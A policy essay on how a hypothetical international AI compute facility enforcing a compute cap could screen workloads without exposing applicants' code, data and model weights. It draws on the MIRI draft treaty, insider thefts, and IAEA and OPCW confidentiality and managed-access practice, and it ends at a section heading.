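# Protecting applicants' code, data and model weights when an international AI compute facility screens workloads

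## What reviewers need to see and what applicants could lose

An international AI compute facility would be a data centre that several states run jointly, where firms, universities and governments could do AI work that a treaty allows only under supervision. The idea accompanies proposals for a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. An applicant would submit a workload, meaning the code, data, starting weights and computing time for a job. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them and knows the model's architecture can run the model. Reviewers, who may be people or programs, would screen the workload by deciding, before and during the run, whether the rules permit it. To decide, they would want to inspect what may be the most valuable things the applicant owns.

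No such facility exists, and no treaty caps AI computing, though some have been drafted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with commentary for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single additions and multiplications. It bans any training run above 10^24 operations and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. Only runs over 10^22 need approval and monitoring. For scale, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its model V3. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. Miotti (2023), in *An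 international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed the same ceiling, with regulation starting at 10^21.

For a run that needs approval, the developer's state would give an international technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations. The body's staff would get supervised access to the data, either on site or through an approved secure channel, with access logs and safeguards against copying. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, gives in-person reading at the training facility as the example. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take away data or storage devices. The technical body could also ask for checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during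 training, up to and including the finished model.

Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. Their notes list what needs guarding: personal identifying information, health information, classified data, trade secrets, and banking data under secrecy laws. A footnote on security and privacy adds that the technical body should get only the information it needs, without access to military secrets or user data, through methods "narrowly scoped when possible". That is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty, which covers all the code and all the data.

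The MIRI draft mostly leaves large data centres in private hands and sends inspectors to them. Only the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and work remotely. At a shared facility, every applicant would work remotely and keep its secrets on machines in somebody else's building.

### Four questions for the reviewer

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because someone has to identify which models, data and code a developer used before anyone can test them. Under a cap, this checking means answering four questions.

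| Question | Where the reviewer finds the answer | What a thief finds in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing will the run use? | Number of chips, hours, number format, efficiency of the code | Engineering methods |
| What kind of run is it? | Training code and starting weights | Algorithms and the existing model |
| Which data does it use? | The training data | The dataset and any personal records in it |
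| What will the trained model be able to do? | Tests on checkpoints and final weights | The finished product |

Take a firm that wants to train its own 100-billion-parameter model further, on 100 chips for 14 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the total is

100 chips × 14 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 operations.

This is above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and below its limit for post-training, so the firm may go ahead if the reviewers approve.

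The margin is too thin for a reviewer to confirm the total by counting chip-hours. Suppose the chips are Nvidia H100s, the unit in which the draft measures capacity. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of them, running efficiently in 8-bit arithmetic, reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, or about 10^15 per second per chip. At that speed, the firm's 100 chips would perform 1.2 × 10^23 operations in the same fortnight, which would break the limit. The same 33,600 chip-hours can therefore fall on either side of the limit, depending on the number format and how well the code is written. Power readings might narrow the range, but inspecting the code is the most reliable check.

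The limit depends on the kind of run. If the firm had started from random weights instead of a finished model, its limit would be 10^24, ten times higher. An applicant therefore has a motive to pass off post-training as training from scratch, so a reviewer has reason to check the starting weights as well as the code.

An applicant's data mainly helps reviewers judge what a workload is for. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a run is medical without looking at the training data.

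Reviewers can't be sure at the time of application what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training, so they count operations as a proxy for capability. Reviewers who want better evidence have to test checkpoints, so screening continues during the training run and involves the model's weights.

### What a thief could carry away

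The secrets in a workload differ in how easily someone can copy them and in whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. The research plan is the smallest. It can fit in one sentence, such as that the firm thinks a certain kind of data is worth two weeks of computing on 100 chips, and a reviewer learns it from the application form before opening any files. The plan loses most of its value once the firm publishes or ships a product, so a firm whose plan leaks loses a head start. Algorithms are almost as easy to copy. A new training method may be a few lines of code or a single idea that a competent engineer can remember, so searching reviewers' bags can't prevent a leak, and a court can't make a rival forget the method afterwards.

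Training data is so bulky that stealing all of it requires a storage device or a network link, and a reader who memorises a page gains little. But if the data includes personal information, a single record can be enough to harm a patient or customer who never applied to the facility, and a leaked medical history can't be replaced like a bank card.

Model weights are far too large for a person to memorize, but they can be sent over a network very quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the firm's model takes up about 200 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link would transmit in 160 seconds. The copy would work as well as the original, and although the firm could train a successor, it could not recall the copy.

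No single precaution therefore covers everything. A facility can protect weights and bulk data by controlling storage devices and outgoing traffic, even if people read the code freely. It can protect algorithms and plans only by limiting who reads them or what those readers can do with the knowledge later.

### Who might take it

Facility staff have administrator accounts and physical access to the hardware, so they can reach every file unless something stops them, though many would not know which files matter. Reviewers may have access to less, but they understand what they read and are authorised to read it. People able to judge advanced training code tend to come from AI developers and may return to one. In the MIRI draft, reviewers answer to two rival governments. Other users of the facility are not entitled to see anything, but their jobs may run on neighbouring machines and shared networks.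 The host state controls the police and the courts, and can put pressure on staff or enter the building.

Insiders committed two well-documented thefts, one of nuclear technology and one of AI technology, without having to break in.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch firm FDO in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that within a week Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent, and that he returned many times. *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair, reports that the rules required all three Urenco states to agree before a foreigner could see such information. Dutch intelligence began to watch Khan soon after he started, because he asked about matters outside his own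 work. Even so, late in 1974 he received the designs of two advanced German centrifuges to translate into Dutch, and had them to himself for 16 days.

Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. His plant there first enriched uranium in April 1978. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Laufer writes that prosecutors did not prosecute him again, in part because they could not obtain the documents he had taken. Khan's network later sold centrifuges abroad. In 2004 Dutch officials told their parliament that enrichment technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

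The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from the company's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the pages to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge while he was in China to make it look as though he was at the office.

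In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September he received a sentence of one day less than twelve months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

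Both men were employees with months or years of access, whereas a visiting reviewer might have days. We also can't estimate from two cases how often insiders steal. But the cases do show that access granted for ordinary work can be enough for theft, and that legal action may come long after the copying. Khan's case also shows that people can suspect an insider for years and still give him the plans.

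### The argument against the facility

These facts feed an argument that a facility of this kind cannot work:

1. Sound screening needs content. A reviewer who sees none of the code, data or weights cannot tell a permitted run from a forbidden one.
2. Anyone who sees the content can steal it.
3. Applicants who fear theft stay away or conceal.

If all three hold, a facility gets few honest applications when it demands to see applicants' code, data and model weights, but approves runs it cannot judge when it doesn't see them.

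The third premise has the least direct evidence, since there are no applicants to observe, and it depends on what alternatives applicants have. Under the MIRI draft, any cluster larger than 16 H100s has to sit in a monitored site, so the firm in the example could not move its 100 chips to an unmonitored one. It could drop the project, or it could conceal the work, for instance by splitting its run of 4.8 × 10^22 operations into five pieces, each just under the monitoring threshold, and hoping that nobody adds them up. States can also decline to join, or leave on twelve months' notice under the terms MIRI describes. So the premise seems plausible, perhaps more so for states than for firms.

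Each family of protective methods avoids relying on one of the premises. Summary review, in which the reviewer works from the applicant's description of the workload, avoids the first. So does the use of usage records, which cover what a facility can measure from outside, such as chip-hours, power and network traffic. Zero-knowledge proofs also avoid it, by proving mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The decision still depends on the content, but the reviewer never has to see it.

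Other methods target the second premise. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits on where inspectors go and what they see. Controlled code reading applies the same idea to software by letting a person read everything but making it hard to take anything away. An information barrier is a device that examines the secret object in place of a human inspector and displays only an agreed result. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide code and data during processing, even from the machine's operator. A checking program that both sides have approved could run inside the protected area and examine the workload without anyone reading it.

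Legal duties of secrecy, such as those that bind the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), do not dispute the first two premises, and treaty protections against the host state mostly don't either. They address the third, by attaching serious enough consequences to theft that applicants come anyway. Khan and Ding both broke rules that already bound them, which may make this reply look like the weakest. But inspectors have worked under legal duties of secrecy for decades, whereas Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or stress-tested.

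## The IAEA's legal duty of confidentiality

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons, work it calls safeguards. Its inspectors see production figures, plant layouts and sometimes the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium, the technology that A. Q. Khan stole. States let them in partly because the agency has promised to keep what they learn secret. A shared compute facility could copy most of that promise into its founding treaty.

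### How the promise grew

The agency's 1956 Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. They also may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states undertake not to influence them. The confidentiality rule does not limit what staff may ask to see.

That limit came with INFCIRC/66, a set of inspection rules. In 1965 the rules were approved by the Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the agency. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the text in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). When the agency reviews a plant's design, it may ask only for the minimum information the review requires. A staff member who learns a secret may pass it only to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General has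 authorised to know it because they need it for their safeguards work. According to the IAEA's account of the legal framework, these rules become binding only when an agreement with a particular state incorporates them.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. INFCIRC/153, the standard text for the resulting agreements, commits the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA may give specific information about a state only to its Board and to staff who need it, and only as far as the work requires. It can publish summaries only if the states concerned agree, whereas under the earlier INFCIRC/66 the Board could decide on its own to publish summarised lists of safeguarded items.

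INFCIRC/153 limits every agency request to the minimum information needed. It also lets a state keep design documents on its own premises if the state regards them as particularly sensitive. Inspectors read them there, and the state must keep them available for further inspection.

US regulations show how a company can use this clause. A firm licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can ask it not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a location where the document will be kept available to inspectors. If it refuses, it must give reasons and at least ten days' notice before sending the document. Under a later version of the rule, the NRC must weigh the owner's competitive position against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA, and take the IAEA's duty of confidentiality into account. That duty presumably counts against the firm, because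 it suggests the document would be safe with the IAEA.

States also have a say in who inspects them. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the Director General appoints an inspector with the Board's approval, and the agency then proposes the inspector to each state where he or she would work. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can object then or later, and the agency must propose someone else. If a state refuses so often that inspections suffer, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The later Additional Protocol speeds this up by treating a state as having accepted an inspector unless it objects within three months.

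If the agency broke its promise, the injured state could bring a claim under international law. If negotiation did not settle a dispute over the agreement, it could go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by those two. The company whose secret had leaked could not bring such a claim, because only the state and the agency are parties to the agreement.

### What states feared in 1996

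In August 1991 the Director General reported to the Board that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, and the agency began a long review of its powers. This led to the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), under which a state declares much more about its nuclear research, plans and manufacturing, and admits inspectors to many more places. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs from the meeting records how states negotiated it.

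The agency's secretariat, its permanent staff, included no article on secrecy in its first two drafts. After Mexico asked for one in March 1996, the third draft contained a single sentence promising a "stringent regime". In July, Japan objected that the sentence provided no mechanism for protecting confidential information, although the agency would soon hold far more of it. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on the subject.

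The secretariat agreed that the article should be more explicit. Its representatives said the practical tasks were to guard the information physically and to prevent leaks by staff, including retired staff. They were also considering penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But they wanted to leave the practical measures out of the protocol so that the agency could keep improving them.

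Other states sent in proposals of their own, with mixed results.

| State | What it asked for | What Article 15 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Handling principles, staff conditions and breach procedures; approval by the Board and an annual report to it | All three subjects and the Board's approval, with "periodic" review instead of an annual report |
| Argentina | Protection for "technological" secrets as well as commercial and industrial ones | The added word |
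| Spain | A statement of the agency's responsibility if it fails to keep a secret | No such statement |
| Germany | A duty on every member state to treat a leak by agency staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws | No such duty |
| Brazil | Joint action by the agency and the injured state against the people responsible | No such clause |
| South Korea | An independent commission of a few states to enforce the rules and watch the inspectors | No such commission |

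No known leak had prompted any of this. Spain said that confidentiality had never been a problem at the agency, and Rosenthal and colleagues, writing in 2010, knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty under INFCIRC/153. States worried about how much more information they would have to hand over, and about what would happen if it did leak. Brazil argued for giving the agency less information because an inspector who revealed it after leaving the agency would be difficult to prosecute.

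The states that wanted better internal rules mostly got them. Article 15 also covers all confidential information that reaches the agency, after Germany, Iran, the United States and others resisted a British proposal to drop the words that made this clear. States that wanted enforcement by someone outside the secretariat, or a fixed consequence for leaks, got much less. Article 15 requires procedures for breaches, but it lets the secretariat and the Board decide what happens after a breach and who is responsible for acting.

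The secretariat described its confidentiality rules to the Board in February 1997. In March the Board generally endorsed them and asked for a supplement. In May, when it approved the protocol, the Board told the Director General to keep the rules under review and to report on them periodically. It received the supplement in November. Further papers followed in 1998, 1999 and 2002, and the 1998 paper included notices reminding staff of their obligations.

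### Secrecy in daily practice

The agency marks documents by sensitivity and opens files only to staff whose work requires them. New staff swear an oath of service, and the staff rules bind them to secrecy even after they leave. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks, but it has no criminal courts. To put an inspector on trial, a state would need a law that covers the leak, and the Director General would have to waive the inspector's immunity for official acts. Germany's proposal would have filled this gap. Without it, an inspector who lives in Austria, is a citizen of a second country and sells the secret of a firm in a third may have broken his contract without committing a crime that any of the three countries can easily prosecute.

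Some information has to leave the department that collects it. The inspected state normally receives a statement of results within 60 days of an inspection. The Board receives the agency's conclusions every year, but the detailed evaluation of each state stays inside the agency. When the agency is in dispute with a state, however, the Director General reports details to the 35 governments on the Board, as he has done for many years about Iran, and news agencies have often quoted these reports the same day. In a report on how it plans inspections, the IAEA (2013) listed stringent protection of information and reporting of findings to the Board in the same set of principles. The two are in tension because every government that reads a finding could leak it.

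### The chemical weapons annex

Japan's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The Convention entered into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. Chemical companies had much the same worry as nuclear ones, since an inspector who looks for nerve agents in a commercial plant may learn how the company makes its pesticides. The annex has four parts, which cover handling information, staff conduct, protecting sensitive installations during visits, and breaches.

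The OPCW's rules on breaches go well beyond Article 15. The head of the OPCW must promptly start an investigation if there is sufficient indication of a breach or if a member state alleges one, so a state doesn't first have to show that its complaint has merit. Member states must help with the investigation as far as they can. Staff sign personal secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. If the investigation finds that someone broke their agreement, the head of the OPCW must punish them, and in serious cases may lift their immunity so that a national court can try them.

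A dispute between a member state and the OPCW goes to a separate body, the Confidentiality Commission, which resembles what South Korea wanted for the IAEA. A preparatory body drafted the commission's rules along with the rest of the confidentiality policy, according to OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019). The conference of all member states appointed 20 people to the commission in May 1997, according to OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). The commission answers to that conference and not to the secretariat, whose conduct it might have to judge. OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists its operating procedures, which the member states last revised in November 2022.

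The commission may play an essential part in upholding trust in the OPCW's handling of secrets, as the OPCW says, but it appears never to have had a real dispute to settle, so we can't tell how it would treat a state that claimed a serious loss. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, which limits what such a state could win, and companies have no right to bring a case. A firm would have to persuade its government to complain, and the best result might be a dismissed official and a finding in its favour.

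For a compute facility, the annex is still the better starting point. Requiring an automatic investigation costs little until someone makes an allegation, and applicants have more reason to trust a body that the facility's managers do not control. The drafters would have to decide whether to keep the exemption from liability. Without it, the member states would have to cover losses from leaked secrets that might be worth billions of dollars.

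### UNSCOM

The worst known abuse of an international inspection body happened in Iraq and involved the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), not the IAEA. The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few employees of its own and borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them.

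Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other members of the Security Council had tried to use inspections for their own ends.

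The officials' admission and Ekéus's account establish that at least one government used the inspections as cover for espionage. How much UNSCOM's leaders knew is less clear. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, denied that he had allowed it. Some critics allege that the intelligence was used to help choose targets for the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, but the public evidence for this is weaker.

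UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq after the bombing. When the Security Council set up a successor in December 1999, it required the staff to be international civil servants, so that the United Nations rather than their home governments would employ them. The same rule would be sensible for reviewers at a compute facility, but awkward to apply, because a facility that can't match what AI developers pay would be tempted to borrow reviewers from them. Changing employers also doesn't end an old loyalty or prevent a government from recruiting someone who already has a UN contract.

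### Iran's accusations

In June 2010, Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, saying that they had filed a false report and disclosed its contents too early. The agency replied that it had full confidence in both. After several Iranian nuclear scientists were murdered between 2010 and 2012, Iranian officials suggested that the killers had used information from UN bodies, including the IAEA.

The accusations of June 2025 were more specific. Iran's intelligence ministry announced that it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian news agencies published some of them, presenting them as proof that Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, was coordinating with Israel and that confidential Iranian letters had reached Israel. On 13 June Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several more scientists. Within three weeks Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with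 the agency.

Grossi rejected the claim that his agency had prepared the way for the attack, arguing that its latest report on Iran contained little new information. That answers the charge of bias, but not the charge that somebody passed on letters or names. The leak remains an allegation. The published papers come from one party to the conflict, and even genuine Israeli copies of Iranian letters would not show who supplied them. Israel had other sources, including the nuclear archive its agents took from Tehran in 2018.

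Grossi, in turn, told reporters in June 2025 that the agency had determined that Iran had possessed confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. If he is right, an inspected state obtained its inspectors' files. A compute facility would face the same danger, because it would keep many applicants' secrets in one place, and a state might apply mainly to get closer to the other applicants' secrets.

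These episodes show how hard it is for the IAEA to disprove a claim that its staff leaked a state's secrets, though they don't prove that any leak ever happened. To show that it had passed nothing on, the agency might have to reveal what it held and who had read it, which it has promised to keep confidential. Under Article 15, the secretariat would investigate itself, subject to the Board. An independent commission could at least read the access logs in private and publish a finding.

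### Applying the duty to model weights

Suppose the firm with the 100-billion-parameter model submits its two-week job to a facility that has copied these rules. The minimum-information rule would help the firm, because reviewers would have to explain why they needed all the training code and data, which the MIRI draft demands, if they only had to check whether the job stayed below 10^23 operations. The right to have sensitive documents examined on its own premises would help little, because the firm's files would already be at the facility.

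The right to object to a reviewer would be valuable because the firm could ask its government to reject anyone who had recently worked for a competitor. But few people can do the job, so a state that objected repeatedly could halt screening. In September 2023 Iran used a right under its safeguards agreement to withdraw its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and Grossi protested that this seriously hampered the agency's work. A compute facility could refuse to run a job until the applicant accepted a reviewer, whereas the IAEA cannot stop a nuclear plant that is already operating.

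The duty of secrecy itself works by deterrence. A reviewer who thinks only of money will keep quiet if

chance of punishment × cost of the punishment > value of the secret.

If a buyer offers $5 million for the weights and the thief has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the punishment has to be as bad for him as losing more than $50 million to deter him. Dismissal and the sentence of less than a year that Ding received both fall far short of this. A reviewer acting for his own government might not expect any punishment if he could get home. Better access logs would raise the chance of punishment, and a treaty duty to prosecute, like the one Germany proposed, would make the punishment heavier. Neither would recover stolen weights, so a rival could go on using the firm's model even if the firm won its case before a confidentiality commission.

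The IAEA's good record on confidentiality is therefore weaker evidence for a compute facility than it first appears. A competitor who buys a plant's output figures from an inspector still has to build the plant, but one who obtains a finished model's weights can run the model without training it. For weights, a legal duty can only supplement measures that stop the file from leaving the building.

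The duty of confidentiality is more useful for research plans and algorithms, because it can govern how a reviewer later uses what he remembers. Five years of secrecy, the OPCW's term, would probably outlast the value of most research plans. Proving a breach is the harder problem, because a former reviewer who joins an AI company may use what he learned without copying a line of code, and he may not always know where an idea came from. A facility could bar reviewers from working for AI developers for a year or two after they leave. This would be much easier to check, but the facility would have to pay them for the lost time.

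### What secrecy costs everyone else

Confidentiality rules that protect an applicant's secrets from its rivals also prevent those rivals from checking the inspectors' work. In its report for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 47 of the 82 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For the other 35, it could conclude this only about their declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. Rosenthal and colleagues note that these annual reports give general results of work under the protocol but no results for individual states. According to the IAEA's glossary, the committees that review the evaluation of each state are also part of the agency.

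The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, accepts that the IAEA has to protect confidential information. But FDD (2017) argued that the agency should also be open enough for the international community to track how it meets its verification obligations and whether states' funding has a measurable effect.

At a compute facility the problem would be worse, because states would be judging one another's AI programmes. A rival government that learned the facility had approved a run of 4.8 × 10^22 operations as post-training would have to trust that the reviewers had examined the starting weights, counted the operations correctly and not favoured the applicant. If it did not trust them, it would probably ask for its own nationals to be among the reviewers, and the applicant would then have to reveal its secrets to people who might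 be working for that government.

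## Limiting what inspectors see on site

An applicant has less to fear from a reviewer who may be working for a rival government if the reviewer never learns its secrets. Some nuclear and chemical inspections already limit what inspectors can learn. Managed access restricts where they go and what they see, and an information barrier shows them only the answer to an agreed question, often as a red or green light. The IAEA's duty of secrecy governs what inspectors do with information they already have. Because these two methods stop inspectors from acquiring the information, the owner doesn't have to rely on their honesty or on a court.

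### The centrifuge halls

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Operators pipe many centrifuges together into cascades. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use fuel of up to 5%, and the IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with different piping or repeated passes, material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore want to enter the cascade halls, but owners want to keep them out to protect the design of the machines, which is what Khan stole from Urenco. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces Iran's first centrifuges to the stolen designs.

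In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA negotiator recalls that the Dutch plant at Almelo once refused to let in an inspector the agency had sent. He says inspectors could work outside the halls, but then could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further. According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, such disputes delayed an agreed approach for more than a decade.

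In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Even the three Urenco partners disagreed, and by late 1981, Walker writes, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle the terms for Almelo on their own.

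An American contribution to the project shows how the negotiators narrowed the choice of inspection strategies. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and method for a plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. They judged 84 usable and merged these into ten strategies, ranging from inspectors carrying instruments through the halls every week or month to monitors on the roof. Access to the floor of the cascade hall would give inspectors most of what they needed but also expose the most technology. Monitors high in the crane bays, or behind ports in the outer wall, would reveal less.

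Some options kept inspectors out altogether by having plant employees carry the instruments. Gordon and colleagues rejected having an employee walk round with a camera while the inspector gave directions from outside, because the employee could easily film the wrong place. They accepted fixed cameras, since the inspector would know where each one was and what it covered. For sealed instruments carried by employees, they wanted encrypted signals and a separate device to prove the instruments' location.

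The project finished early in 1983 with a compromise. Under its terms, which Menzel published in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, inspectors make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) report in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that the operator must let inspectors into the halls within two hours of a request. They also report that, at plants up to a certain size, the project expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them, where inspectors weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves. In two hours, an operator can cover a sensitive part or put away drawings, but probably can't rebuild the piping of a cascade.

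Inside, inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the project also wanted a "go/no-go" measurement to show whether the gas was below 20% enrichment. *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes equipment that does this by measuring gamma rays from the pipes that serve the cascades, so inspectors can get a yes-or-no answer without opening a machine.

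The measurement covers only the gas in the pipe at that moment. In the 1990s the IAEA added swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and a laboratory analyses single uranium particles from the cloths. The particles can show that a plant made highly enriched uranium before the inspectors came. They can also show other materials and activities, so a swipe reveals more than a go/no-go reading.

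Inspectors can also infer sensitive details from what they are allowed to see. Suppose a plant with a declared capacity of 1 million units of enrichment work a year contains 100,000 centrifuges. An inspector who counts them can calculate that each performs about 10 units a year, which is a good guide to how advanced the design is.

The approach had a serious gap because the project did not address undeclared feed. An operator could run extra uranium through the plant, keep it below 20%, and take the product elsewhere for further enrichment. In 2006, Boyer and colleagues wrote that inspectors still could not detect this, despite visiting these plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year. They proposed that the operator file details of every cylinder of uranium, almost in real time, in a tamper-resistant computer. Inspectors would arrive at random and compare the entries with the cylinders attached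 to the plant.

In their example, an operator has understated the plant's capacity by a fifth and needs 19 days to make the amount that the IAEA wants to detect, choosing from 351 days in the year when no scheduled stocktaking is under way. With 13 random visits, the chance of catching the undeclared cylinders is

1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 ≈ 51%.

This check takes place at the stations where operators attach cylinders, which at Portsmouth were to be outside the centrifuge buildings. Inspectors could close much of the gap without seeing any more of the machines. The IAEA later adopted random visits and daily declarations of this kind. It has acknowledged other weaknesses in the 1983 model, and warns that some plants might produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb faster than people used to assume.

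### Brazil's screens at Resende

Brazil wanted to show inspectors even less. The operator of a plant at Resende hid its centrifuges, which Brazil's navy had developed, behind panels. In 2004, before the plant opened, the IAEA asked for a better view. Brazil refused, saying it was protecting its own technology from industrial espionage. Some outside critics suspected that it wanted to conceal a resemblance to Urenco's designs, which Brazil denied.

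The two sides settled late that year. Brazil kept the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them, and inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and out. Enrichment began in 2006. The compromise was possible because inspectors can learn more from the piping than from the inside of a rotor about whether a plant is set up for high enrichment. But inspectors who can't see the machines have more trouble checking the plant's capacity, which the cheat in Boyer and colleagues' example starts by understating.

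### Who decides what is necessary

The Hexapartite terms covered one type of plant, and Brazil negotiated its screens case by case. By contrast, Article 7 of the Additional Protocol gives every state that accepts the protocol a general right to ask for managed access to stop sensitive weapons-related technology from spreading, meet safety or security requirements, or protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from carrying out the work needed to give "credible assurance" that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

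Rosenthal and colleagues use the meeting records to show that states argued mainly over which reasons would justify managed access. Germany proposed adding "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked. Australia suggested national security but later withdrew its support because the phrase could be read in too many ways. Germany also wanted to make managed access compulsory because the protocol took safeguards into new territory. The secretariat replied that it could not insist on restrictions that a state did not want.

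The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, and the IAEA decides which inspection activities are necessary. Greece asked for the text to state the IAEA's role, but the chairman said that everyone already understood it that way, so the IAEA's authority to decide what is necessary rests on the negotiating record.

The two sides have little time to work out the details. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours when they are already at the site for another inspection, and sometimes less. The secretariat said that inspectors in field trials reached the place they had asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record about how the two sides should agree on covers and routes that quickly. However, a state may name its sensitive places in advance, and the secretariat reported that this had worked easily in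 the trials.

If a compute facility copied Article 7, the firm with the 100-billion-parameter model could declare its training code a commercial secret. The reviewers could reply that they had to read the code to count the operations, and the rule would let them read it. Managed access therefore protects a secret only where inspectors can get the information they need another way.

### Instruments that give one answer

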